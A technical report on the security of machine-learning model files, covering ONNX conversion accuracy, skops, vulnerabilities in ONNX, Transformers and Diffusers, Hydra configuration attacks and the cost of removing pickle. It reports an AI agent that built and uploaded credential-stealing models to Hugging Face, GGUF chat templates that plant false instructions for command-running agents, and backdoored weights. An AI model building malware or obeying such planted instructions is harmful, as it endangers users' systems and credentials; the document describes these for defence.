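*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* explains that scikit-learn rounds the input to 32 bits but keeps the threshold in 64. A converter that rounds both to the nearest 32-bit number will sometimes change the model's prediction. The solution is to always round the threshold down.

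| Method | Input | Threshold | Does the input pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic | 0.1000000005 | 0.1 | No |
| Scikit-learn | 0.10000000149 | 0.1 | No |
| Simple conversion to 32 bits | 0.10000000149 | 0.10000000149 | Yes |
| Conversion with a lowered threshold | 0.10000000149 | 0.09999999404 | No |

The lowered threshold always gives the same answer as scikit-learn, because no 32-bit number lies between 0.09999999404 and 0.1. The same page compares the two methods on 40,000 pairs of inputs and thresholds, all extremely close to 1. Simple rounding changed the answer for 5.75% of the pairs, and the lowered threshold changed none. Real data would rarely fall so close to a threshold.

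This solution doesn't work for LightGBM, a popular library for building many trees, because it compares inputs and thresholds as 64-bit numbers. In LightGBM, 0.1 passes and 0.1000000005 fails. Once both inputs are rounded to the same 32-bit number, no threshold can separate them. In a GitHub discussion in February 2025, a developer of the converter said a newer ONNX tree operator should solve the problem. That operator stores its thresholds as a tensor, which can hold 64-bit numbers.

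Steps before the tree can cause the same problem. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* gives an example, deliberately built to fail, in which a model scales its inputs and passes them to a tree. Scikit-learn scaled them in 64 bits and the ONNX version in 32. One prediction differed by 191, more than four times the size of some of the correct values. Scaling in 64 bits in both versions and rounding just before the tree reduced the largest difference to 0.00002, but this required adding rounding steps to the original model and retraining it.

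In a forest of many trees, small errors can also build up as the runtime adds the trees' results. ONNX has an option that splits the forest into groups and adds the groups' totals in 64 bits.

### Testing an exported model

A test of an exported model should compare its outputs with the original model's and check whether both sets of outputs lead to the same decisions. The test should also use inputs that are likely to reveal errors.

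Exact equality is too strict for outputs, since two runtimes may add numbers in a different order and round differently. There is no standard tolerance either. Jajal and colleagues note that PyTorch's own checking tool used 0.0000001, while the program that generated their artificial models used 0.001. A fixed limit also suits some outputs better than others, so a common rule allows a larger difference for larger numbers:

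|new − old| ≤ *a* + *r* × |old|

With *a* = 0.00001 and *r* = 0.0001, an output of 0.5 may change by up to 0.00006 and an output of 1,000 by up to about 0.1. The team should choose *a* and *r* to suit the application.

An output can stay within the tolerance and still change a decision. If a bank approves loans with a score of at least 0.5, a change from 0.50001 to 0.49999 turns an approval into a rejection. For a classifier whose outputs are in a table with one row per input, this code checks both:

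```
assert (abs(new - old) <= 1e-5 + 1e-4 * abs(old)).all()
assert (new.argmax(axis=1) == old.argmax(axis=1)).all()
```

The second line checks that the old and new results give the highest score to the same class in each row. The old results can be predictions researchers recorded before the export.

Comparing overall accuracy is not enough. Rane showed this with models that the converters had also shrunk by storing each number in 8 bits. Four of these conversions kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's.

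| Image classifier and converter | Change in accuracy | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50, ONNX Runtime | −0.15 points | 4.07% |
| ResNet 50, ExecuTorch | −0.48 points | 2.48% |
| ResNet 50, LiteRT | −0.42 points | 2.42% |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | −0.06 points | 3.65% |

In the first case, the new model corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones. About 100 other images went from one wrong class to another. A user might see a photo's label change from golden retriever to cocker spaniel after an update, even though the reported accuracy was almost the same.

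An 8-bit conversion also depends on the sample data that the converter uses to choose its rounding. Two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet 50, made with the same settings but different samples, classified 3.44% of images differently. Each new conversion therefore needs a new test, even if the settings are the same.

Nearly all the changes in these four conversions affected images on which the original model had low confidence. Rane used this to design a test that needs little compute. It runs the original model on a pool of 2,000 training inputs, picks the 200 with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes, and flags the conversion if the converted model changes its decision on any of them. The test caught all 46 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions and flagged none of the 35 that had changed none. A random set of 200 inputs missed two image conversions and two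 text conversions.

The same idea applies to other weaknesses of exported models, though each needs its own inputs.

| Possible fault | Inputs to test |
|---|---|
| A missing branch | At least one input for every branch in the original code |
| A fixed input size | Single inputs and batches, and short and long texts |
| A rounded threshold in a decision tree | Values exactly at the threshold and just above and below it |
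| Different treatment of unusual data | Zeros, missing values and very large numbers |

Testing a threshold deep inside a tree takes some care, because an input reaches it only by taking the right branch at every earlier split. One way is to start with a real record that reaches the threshold and change only the value compared with it.

### skops for scikit-learn models

Teams that need the scikit-learn object itself can save it with skops, whose loader builds only types of object that it trusts by default or that the user has approved. Suppose a file contains a decision tree:

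```
from skops.io import get_untrusted_types, load

get_untrusted_types(file="model.skops")
# returns ["sklearn.tree._tree.Tree"]

model = load("model.skops", trusted=["sklearn.tree._tree.Tree"])
```

The first command lists the types that need approval without building the model. The second loads the file with one approved type. A program that passes the whole list from the first command to the second approves whatever types the file contains. skops accepted trusted=True as a shortcut for this until version 0.10. A production program should have its own reviewed list and refuse any type not on it.

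Approving a type doesn't mean its contents are safe. According to the skops changelog, version 0.15 stopped trusting scikit-learn's tree type by default because a file can contain a tree with invalid branch positions. Scikit-learn doesn't check these positions, so the program can crash when it makes a prediction. Users now have to approve the type to load even an ordinary decision tree, so it is useful to check the file's integrity as well.

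The loader has also had more serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) describes one in version 0.11.0 and earlier that let a file run code while showing the user a misleading list of types. NVD's *CVE-2025-54413* describes a similar flaw that was easier to exploit. Version 0.12.0 fixed both, and version 0.15 fixed two more. One of those was in the command that updates old skops files, because the command trusted every type in them. The developers now call the loader ready for production, but an organisation should use version 0.15 or later.

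skops can't save a model that contains a programmer's own functions. It can save an object of a custom class, but production needs the class's source code to load it. The developers also advise loading a model with the same scikit-learn version that saved it, so skops doesn't solve pickle's compatibility problem. The command that converts old pickle files to skops loads the pickle without restrictions, so it belongs in an isolated job.

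### PT2 and MLflow's defaults

PT2 is PyTorch's own format for a model's graph and weights. It suits teams that want to keep using PyTorch in production but don't want to depend on the model's source code. PyTorch captures the graph with the same software that its new ONNX exporter uses, so PT2 has the same difficulty with branches and needs the same tests.

MLflow can save PyTorch models as PT2 but lists several restrictions. The user has to provide an example input, the model can accept only tensors, and MLflow can't save models in PyTorch's older TorchScript format this way. A PT2 model has to run on the device it was saved from, so one saved on a machine's first GPU won't load on a CPU or even on a second GPU. If production has no GPUs, the export job should move the model to a CPU before saving it. Parts of a PT2 file still rely on pickle, although MLflow lists the format as pickle-free.

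MLflow's documentation is inconsistent about MLflow's default formats. A notice at the top of the page says that pickle-free formats "will become the default in an upcoming MLflow release", but further down it says that scikit-learn models "still use skops by default". For PyTorch, the page consistently describes PT2 as optional now and the default later, and warns that the change will break some existing programs.

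A team can avoid the uncertainty by always setting serialization_format to "skops" or "pt2" when it saves a model. The registry should still check the files, since somebody may forget.

### Security flaws in software that reads ONNX

ONNX has no instruction for calling an arbitrary Python function, but a malicious file can still exploit bugs in the software that reads it. Many of these bugs involve weights stored outside the main file. An ONNX file can't be larger than 2 GB, so a large model keeps its weights in separate files, and the main file records their locations. PyTorch's exporter creates a separate weights file by default, even for small models.

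If the program loading a model doesn't properly check the location given for its weights, the model can point to another file on the computer, such as one that holds passwords. The program then loads that file's contents as weights. An attacker who can see the model's outputs, or a copy of the model saved afterwards, may be able to recover the contents. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) showed that ONNX's protection against this checked only the beginning of the location, so a model could still point to a file outside its own folder.

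ONNX's developers strengthened the check, but researchers found other ways around it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) describes one that used a symbolic link, a file that redirects programs to another file. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) explains that one of ONNX's loading functions checked for symbolic links but missed hard links, which give an existing file a second name. Version 1.21.0 fixed both flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-q56x-g2fj-4rj6* (2026) reports a related flaw in saving models, which could let an attacker overwrite a user's files.

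Other programs have had the same flaw. Aikido, a security company, found it in ONNX Runtime 1.21.0 to 1.24.0, and GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tract-Onnx package* (2026) lists it for tract, another program that runs ONNX models. Upgrading the ONNX library therefore doesn't protect a production machine whose runtime uses its own code to read files.

In August 2026, *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) described how TensorRT copied data from an ONNX file into a block of memory without checking that it would fit. An attacker could use this to run code, which is worse than leaking a file. Zero Day Initiative published a second TensorRT flaw with the same possible result that day. NVIDIA released updates. Exploiting either flaw required someone to open a malicious file or web page, so a format ban that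 allows any ONNX file would not have prevented these attacks.

The list is still growing. OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026) describes a way for a model to crash a server by changing internal settings, and *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records a less severe memory error in ONNX versions up to 1.21.x. Developers can fix these flaws, unlike the danger in pickle, without breaking legitimate models, but an organisation benefits only if it installs the updates.

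ONNX also had a function for downloading models directly from GitHub. It normally asked for confirmation if the source was unfamiliar, but NVD's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) explains that an option called `silent` turned off this prompt. The function compared the model's hash with a recorded one, but the record came from the same place as the model, so an attacker could change both. ONNX's developers removed the feature in response, according to Kodem's *CVE-2026-28500*.

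Custom operators are a more deliberate way to add code. If a model needs an operation that ONNX lacks, a developer can write it as compiled code in a separate library. The ONNX file contains only the operator's name, and the production program must register the library with ONNX Runtime before running the model. The library can do anything the program can, so staff should build it from reviewed source code and never use one that comes with a downloaded model.

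ONNX Runtime once let a graph call Python code. ONNX Runtime's *How to use the Python Operator (PyOp)* says the feature is no longer supported, but an old production system might still have it.

A promotion gate can reduce these risks by checking what each graph refers to. It can reject any operator that is not on the organisation's list, and any weights file that is a link or is located outside the model's folder. For models under 2 GB, the simplest approach is to set external_data=False during export, which puts the weights inside the ONNX file. The gate can then reject separate weights files for those models. Larger models need separate weights files, which contain raw numbers and nothing that identifies their format, so a rule that allows only recognised formats needs an exception for them.

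## Attacks that do not need pickle

A ban on pickle blocks only one way a model can do harm. A model in a safe format can still come with Python files, settings that make a library call a function, or text that misleads the person or software using it. In November 2026, researchers found attackers on Hugging Face using Python files in one case and misleading text in another.

### Code that comes with the weights

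Hugging Face's Transformers library contains the code for many architectures, so most repositories need to supply only weights and settings. If an architecture is too new to be in the library, its developer can put Python files in the repository and point to them in config.json, the model's settings file. When someone loads the model, Transformers downloads and imports those files, which runs their code even if the weights are in safetensors.

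The user has to agree first, by turning on an option called trust_remote_code:

```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "lab/new-model", trust_remote_code=True)
```

Penligent, a security vendor, notes that the option is off by default and that Hugging Face tells users to turn it on only after reading the repository's code. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has the same option. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) quotes the error that Diffusers displays when a model needs custom code. The error message links to the file and explains how to allow it. As with PyTorch's restricted loader, changing the setting takes much less effort than reading the code.

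Consent also covers whatever code is in the repository at the time of loading, which may not be the code that somebody reviewed. A user can avoid this by setting the `revision` option to a commit's identifier, so that the library always fetches the same version. Zaban and Shani found a flaw in Transformers that makes this precaution more important. After a user had consented, some loading functions could read the settings from one version of the repository and then fetch code from a newer one. Transformers printed a warning about the change but ran the new code anyway.

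### Flaws in the consent check

Six entries published in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2026 describe ways around this check.

| Library and entry | What went wrong | Vulnerable versions |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827 | The check and the loader used different rules to find custom code | Before 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-45804 | The repository's owner could change the files between the check and the download | Before 0.38.0 |
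| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44513 | The check missed code from a second repository and code loaded with a local copy of a model | Before 0.38.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | A model's settings could make the library fetch and run code from another repository | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | A model's settings could override the user's refusal | 5.2.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | The library saved custom code to disk before asking for consent | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 |

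Zaban and Shani trace all the Diffusers flaws to one cause. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading the model. When it built the model, it looked for custom code again and imported whatever it found, without repeating the check. An attacker only had to make Diffusers find code that the check had missed. Hugging Face fixed this in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where Diffusers imports the code.

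CVE-2026-45804 was the hardest of the three to exploit, because the attacker had only about 0.3 seconds to change the repository. An attacker could not time the change for a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could try repeatedly. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, spread evenly, an average of 0.035 downloads fall within any 0.3 seconds, so the owner would have to switch the files about 29 times to expect one victim.

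CVE-2026-4372 is the most important of the six for an organisation that relies on a format ban. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), Pluto Security found that one entry in config.json could run an attacker's code without warning, even with trust_remote_code turned off. Because the code came from somewhere else, the model itself could consist entirely of safetensors and JSON files and pass a promotion gate that checks only formats.

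SiliconANGLE reports that the flaw affected only machines with the optional kernels package, whereas NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every Transformers version before 5.3.0. Upgrading to 5.3.0, released in March 2026, fixes the flaw in either case. Pluto estimates that the vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times in six months, though many downloads would have been repeated installations by automated systems.

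The other two flaws in Transformers are narrower. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns the code for loading one type of model, LightGlue. With CVE-2026-80047, Transformers still asked before running the custom code, but the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that Transformers might run the saved file later, while loading a model the user does trust. CERT/CC knew of no patch on 1 September and advised users to inspect or clear the folder where Transformers keeps such files.

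### Malicious repositories made by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported a set of malicious repositories that it believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. The agent, ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings.

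The first model was presented as a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.2, but its files were built to steal passwords and access keys. The files could run in three ways.

| Where the code was | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| Python files named in config.json | Leaving trust_remote_code off |
| Two pickle files | PyTorch's restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6 |
| The chat template, a small program that prepares text for the model | The restricted template engine in Transformers, though some other model servers don't have one |

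Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The malicious code published the agent's OpenAI key and database password on Hugging Face.

Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model that contained no weights. Anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code turned on would have run the malicious Python files before the library looked for weights. The model had no pickle file for a scanner to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories, nine of which were only tests. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

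A ban on pickle would have blocked two files in the first model and none in the second. A promotion gate that allows only safetensors, ONNX and JSON files would have blocked both models because of their Python files. However, the gate protects only production, so it would not have protected a researcher who tried either model before promotion.

The main control for this kind of attack is to refuse code supplied by the model. Production programs should leave trust_remote_code off and keep any custom architecture in their own reviewed code. For models loaded through MLflow, its wider switch also refuses model-supplied code. Because the consent check has failed several times, the organisation should also keep the libraries up to date and cut off production's access to the Hugging Face hub. A machine that can't reach the hub can't download the extra code that CVE-2026-4372 relied on.

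Research staff need access to Hugging Face, but the malicious models sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository there. A firewall that allowed all traffic to the site would have let the data out. ThreatRoundup advises letting machines that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### Settings that make a library call functions

A library can also run an attacker's code when the repository contains no code files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this flaw in three libraries, two of which load weights only from safetensors. All three passed a model's settings to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta.

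Hydra has a function called instantiate, which creates an object from a written description. The description gives the name of a class and the arguments for it, such as the number of layers in a network. The libraries' developers apparently overlooked that Hydra accepts the name of any callable, including ordinary functions. Here is a harmless example:

```
{"_target_": "builtins.len",
 "_args_": ["model"]}
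```

If a program passes these settings to instantiate, Hydra imports len, calls it with the text "model", and returns 5. The REDUCE opcode produced the same result in the earlier pickle example. JSON is a safe format because reading it only produces text, numbers and lists, but a program can still treat some of that text as the name of a function to call.

| Library | Developer | Where an attacker could put the settings | Fixed |
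|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, for speech and language models | NVIDIA | A YAML text file inside the model's archive | In version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS, for forecasting | Salesforce | config.json | July 2025 |
| FlexTok, for images | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | config.json, or the header of the safetensors file | June 2025 |

The attack on FlexTok could fit inside a valid safetensors file. The safetensors library returned the header's metadata as plain text, as it should, but FlexTok then converted it into settings and passed them to Hydra. A gate that checks whether a safetensors file is valid would have accepted such a file.

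All three libraries now compare the requested name with an approved list. NeMo's developers also had to check what the name refers to, because a file could otherwise go through an approved package to reach a dangerous module that the package had imported. Hydra's developers took the weaker approach of listing forbidden functions. Unit 42 found this list easy to get around, and Hydra's developers warn users in the documentation not to rely on it alone. The list was not yet in a released version in January 2026.

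Unit 42 had seen no attacks that used these flaws by December 2025. But the flaw in NeMo had existed since at least 2020, and Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on the site depend on, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Not all of these are necessarily vulnerable, because Hydra is safe to use if the settings come from the program's own developers. An intruder did use a related method in July 2026, breaking into Hugging Face partly through dataset settings that made a processing machine run code, according to the security company Elastic.

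A ban on pickle gives very little protection here. It would keep out NeMo's .nemo files, but only because they contain a PyTorch checkpoint, and it would not affect models for Uni2TS or FlexTok. The effective control is a short list of approved names, as recommended earlier for the JSON file that accompanies safetensors weights. An organisation can use such a list in its own programs, but for other people's libraries it has to install updates, as it does for flaws in software that reads ONNX, and limit which libraries are installed in production. A library written to accompany one research paper deserves closer review before it goes into production.

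### Chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files

A language model receives a conversation as one text. The chat template joins the messages, marks who wrote each one, and often adds standing instructions. The software that runs the model applies the template before every reply. A template could add "Answer in French" to each conversation, and the user would get French answers without seeing the instruction.

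GGUF files include the chat template, so whoever publishes a file can change the text the model receives. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The researcher found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. The table combines this account with download counts from *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

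| Account | Models | Downloads | What the template did | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Told the model to start every reply with a certain command | The user had to run the command |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Added a false instruction when a message contained the words "What is" | An AI agent able to run commands had to obey the instruction |

The two Mir2k files also contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program was stored after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the loading software never reads, so neither loading the model nor chatting with it ran the program. The command in the model's replies would have extracted and started the program, but only if the user copied and ran the command.

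The templates could not start the program themselves, because GGUF software written in C++ normally runs templates in a restricted engine that has no access to Python or the operating system. Instead, the attackers could try to persuade a person or an agent to run the command.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. One person may download a file several times, and nobody knows how many users or agents ran a command. The Mir2k account added the malicious instruction only on 26 November, so anyone who downloaded the models earlier got the hidden program without the text that would lead them to run it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled the models.

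Faisal reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. This is far below Ali and Case's rate of one in 2,600, but their tool looked for suspicious requests to the operating system. It would probably have missed all five of these models, because a template that only adds text makes no such requests.

Switching to safetensors would prevent only part of this attack. Because of the 2023 audit, the safetensors library rejects files with extra data at the end. But models in safetensors and PyTorch formats also come with chat templates, usually in a separate text file, and an attacker can alter those in the same way.

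A ban on pickle doesn't help against these attacks. An organisation should review templates like source code. It can keep its own approved copy of each template, or compare a downloaded one with the original developer's version, and treat any later change as a new release. It should also assume that a template might mislead an AI agent, and require approval before an agent runs commands outside an isolated environment.

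A promotion gate can find data hidden at the end of a GGUF file by calculating how long the file should be:

expected size = start of the tensor data + end of the last tensor within that data

If the tensor data starts at byte 1,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 4,001,000,000 bytes long, apart from a little padding. The program in the Mir2k files would add about 11.5 million bytes. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for extra data this way and can rebuild the file without it, leaving the weights unchanged. Checking the length won't reveal a program hidden in the weights, a technique Düzgün traces to a 2021 study called EvilModel. Such a program needs something else to extract and start it.

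### Altered weights

Weights can be harmful in any format because they determine how the model behaves. Someone could retrain a bank's fraud detector to approve every payment with a particular reference, while leaving its other decisions almost unchanged. The file would load normally, and tests without that reference would not reveal the change. Banning pickle helps only by preventing code in the file from changing the weights as they load. Hashes and signatures can detect changes made after the file is hashed or signed. The organisation has to rely on knowing who trained the model, and on tests designed to look for hidden behaviour, to protect itself against tampering during training or a dishonest developer.

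## What it costs to remove pickle entirely

An organisation can remove pickle from its production model files by working through a list of models. Removing it entirely takes far more effort, because Python programs also use pickle for messages, caches and saved work, often in code that the organisation didn't write.

### Three goals that sound alike

A rule of "no pickle" can have any of three goals, and they differ greatly in cost.

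| Goal | What staff have to do | Where pickle remains |
|---|---|---|
| No pickle from outside | Refuse downloaded pickle files, or convert them in isolation | Files that the organisation's own staff save |
| No pickle model files in production | Convert every model before promotion | Research files, and messages and caches in production |
| No pickle anywhere | Replace or rewrite every program that uses pickle | Nowhere |

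Refusing pickle files from outside is the easiest option, but staff lose models that developers publish in no other format. In *model weight issue* on Hugging Face, krupali4655 asked for help with a model that came only as .bin files. Newer versions of the user's libraries would not load them, and the program stopped at 0% with no explanation. Under a ban on outside pickle, staff would also be unable to use such a model until somebody converted it.

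Removing pickle everywhere is hard because it has so many ordinary uses. *Pickle-десериализация в Python* (Antipov, 2026) lists saving an application's state, caching, internal services and passing objects between processes (programs running at the same time). Python's own multiprocessing module uses pickle to pass those objects, so a literal ban would rule out part of the standard library.

Removing pickle from messages between processes would add little security when both processes belong to one program on one machine, because anyone who can alter those messages can usually control the program already. The danger is much greater when the messages cross a network.

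### Pickle sent over a network

A large language model often runs on several machines, which exchange requests and intermediate results. Many developers send this data with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a convenient function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and loads it with pickle. Anyone who can send a message to a program that uses this function can make the program run code.

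Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the company found this flaw in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack accepted messages without checking who had sent them. A ban on pickle model files would not have prevented the attack, because it needed no model file. Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024 by switching the messages to JSON.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in other programs that serve models. Developers had copied it from project to project, and one SGLang file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. The table shows how developers responded, and includes LMDeploy, where the same flaw became known in 2026.

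| Software | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact format for plain data |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added an HMAC check, so that the program can reject messages from senders without the secret key |
| LMDeploy | Replaced pickle with JSON and checked each message against a list of expected fields |
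| SGLang | Began moving to msgpack, with pickle still the default in July 2026 |

LMDeploy checked each message's type only after pickle had loaded it, which was too late, according to Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026). An analysis titled *CVE-2026-76850* adds that ZeroMQ's own authentication would not have been enough, because an attacker could tell LMDeploy which machine to connect to, and LMDeploy would have authenticated to the attacker's machine.

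Such repairs can take a lot of work. The vLLM project's developers never fixed their old engine because they considered the change "fairly invasive", according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*. They had already turned that engine off by default, and they told anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network.

vLLM's developers had to write separate code in the new engine for each kind of data that pickle had handled automatically. The published source code has routines for tensors, NumPy arrays and media inputs, among others. It sends a tensor as a number type, a shape and the raw bytes, much as safetensors stores one. Any unsupported type causes an error unless an administrator turns on a setting that brings pickle back. The error message names the setting, so a developer in a hurry can easily restore pickle.

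SGLang has had more trouble. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes a backup feature that loaded pickle messages from anyone who could reach it. Two weeks later, CERT/CC reported that attackers could get past SGLang's restricted loader because its list of forbidden callables was incomplete. SGLang could also fall back to unrestricted loading for .bin weights. In July, CERT/CC knew of no patches for these flaws and advised users to turn off pickle messages in SGLang's settings.

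Other serving software has had similar flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail* records one in LightLLM. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) describes another in vLLM's connection to Mooncake, which moves intermediate results between machines. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports a critical flaw in how LMCache versions before 0.5.6 load messages sent between processes. An organisation that wants no pickle anywhere has to examine every such program, along with its add-ons and later updates.

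An open network would still be unsafe if pickle were removed from these messages. vLLM's *Security* warns that all traffic between its machines is insecure by default and belongs on an isolated network. vLLM connects these machines using PyTorch features that accept connections from anywhere and don't encrypt messages. Isolating the network is therefore necessary, and usually quicker than rewriting the software. Replacing pickle afterwards is still worthwhile because it makes it harder for an attacker who controls one machine to take over the rest.

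### Caches, explainers and other leftovers

Serving programs also create files that never pass through a promotion gate. For example, vLLM saves compiled versions of a model's calculations to start faster next time. It loads these caches without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code. The vLLM project advises administrators to let only the account that runs the program read or write the cache folder, and to protect the folder as carefully as the software itself.

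Debugging tools can be a problem too. SGLang had a script that used pickle to load requests saved after a crash, so developers could replay them. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who could write to the crash folder, or trick a developer into opening a file, could run code through the script.

Some software can save certain items only with pickle. The table gives three examples from MLflow and a possible replacement for each.

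| Item with no pickle-free option in MLflow | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| SHAP explainer | Rebuild it from reviewed code whenever the program starts |
| PyTorch model in the older TorchScript format | Export the model again from its original source code |
| PyTorch model with inputs that are not tensors | Save only the weights, and keep the model's code in the production program |

A bank that uses SHAP to explain loan decisions could save 100 sample applications as plain numbers. Its program could build a new explainer from these and the converted loan model each time it starts. This slows startup and is impossible if nobody kept suitable sample data. The other two replacements need the model's source code, which may be missing for an old model.

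Users who want to avoid MLflow's planned switch to pickle-free defaults can stay on an older version or explicitly choose pickle. Choosing pickle is better because an older version also lacks later security fixes.

### The cost of converting 200 models

To see which steps take the most time, suppose an organisation wants to convert 200 harmless PyTorch models saved with pickle.

In Kellas and colleagues' survey, PyTorch's restricted loader would have rejected a file in 15.4% of repositories. At that rate, it would reject about 31 of the 200 models. In one test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%), which would mean about 50 false alarms among the 200 models. At DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, there would be one or two.

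The hours in the next table are assumptions, chosen only to make the calculation possible. The calculation uses PickleScan's rate and assumes that ten of the 31 refused models need partial rewriting because they contain custom objects or callables too powerful to approve.

| Task | Models | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the isolated conversion jobs | | | 160 |
| Convert the weights and save the settings separately | 200 | 1 | 200 |
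| Review the callables in refused models | 31 | 6 | 186 |
| Check false alarms from the scanner | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Compare predictions before and after | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Rewrite models that don't convert directly | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | | | 1,796 |

Removing pickle entirely would take one person roughly a year. The following table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

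| Assumption | Range | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to test each model | 1 to 10 | 1,196 to 2,996 |
| Models that need rewriting | 2 to 30 | 1,476 to 2,596 |
| Share that the restricted loader refuses | 5% to 50% | 1,670 to 2,210 |
| Share that the scanner wrongly flags | 0.7% to 25.1% | 1,747 to 1,796 |

Testing time matters most because every model needs a test. A team can reduce it by writing one program that compares predictions for all its models and by recording test results while the original models still work. Deleting unused models saves even more time per model because it avoids every task except building the conversion jobs.

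The choice of scanner changes the total by less than 3%. It would matter more if each false alarm took eight hours to check, because the scanner with the lower false-alarm rate would then save about 390 hours. An organisation that scans new downloads every week would also benefit from a more accurate scanner each time.

The public error rates may not apply to an internal collection, because the refusal rate comes from popular public repositories. The restricted loader refused every YOLO model in the PickleBall test, so a team that relies on YOLO might have all its models refused. Refusals might be rare for a team that saves only weights.

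The scanner rates are also hard to compare with each other. The 25.1% figure comes from 706 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" or had no valid scan result for, while DITTO's 0.7% comes from a broader set of 959.

An organisation can use PyTorch's function for listing unapproved callables to check all 200 files without loading them, rather than rely on the public refusal rate. Converting ten randomly chosen models first would give a better estimate of the testing time than any published figure.

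### Benefits and costs beyond the conversion work

Conversion has benefits besides security. PyTorch notes that programs can read safetensors files with almost no copying in memory, which shortens start-up, and that TensorFlow and other frameworks can use the same files. The faster start-up alone may justify conversion for an organisation that restarts large models many times a day. With an ONNX export, production also no longer depends on researchers' Python libraries.

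The 1,796 hours don't include the extra work for researchers, who lose the convenience of saving any object with one line of code. If 20 researchers each spend an extra hour a week saving their work in other formats, that comes to 920 hours over a 46-week working year. Full removal adds this work every year, whereas a ban limited to production mostly avoids it.

Delays can cost more than labour. Suppose a new fraud model would save a bank $20,000 a week, but it needs 40 hours of rewriting and no specialist is free for three weeks. At $100 an hour, the rewriting costs $4,000, while the delay costs $60,000 in lost savings. An exception with an end date would let the bank use the model in an isolated service in the meantime.

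A strict rule also encourages people to get around it. Kellas and colleagues report that library maintainers have turned off PyTorch's restricted loader for convenience and because of pressure from users. Staff under pressure might do the same, or run a model on a machine that nobody monitors. The organisation would then still have pickle but no record of where it is. It can make this less likely by giving researchers a save function that is as easy to use as pickle and by answering requests for exceptions quickly.

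### Four policies compared

The next table applies the same assumptions to four policies, with 40 of the 200 models assumed to be in production. The estimate for signed pickles is based on an assumed 120 hours to set up signing and half an hour per model to confirm its origin.

| Policy | One-off hours | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal | About 1,800, plus the work on messages, caches and other software | Code supplied with models, altered weights, and flaws in software that reads safer formats |
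| Production ban with conversion | About 490 | Attacks on research machines and conversion jobs, and pickle outside model files |
| Restricted loading everywhere | About 590 | Flaws in the loader, misuse of approved callables, and code that loads pickle without PyTorch |
| Signed internal pickles | About 220 | Files that were already malicious when somebody signed them, and stolen signing keys |

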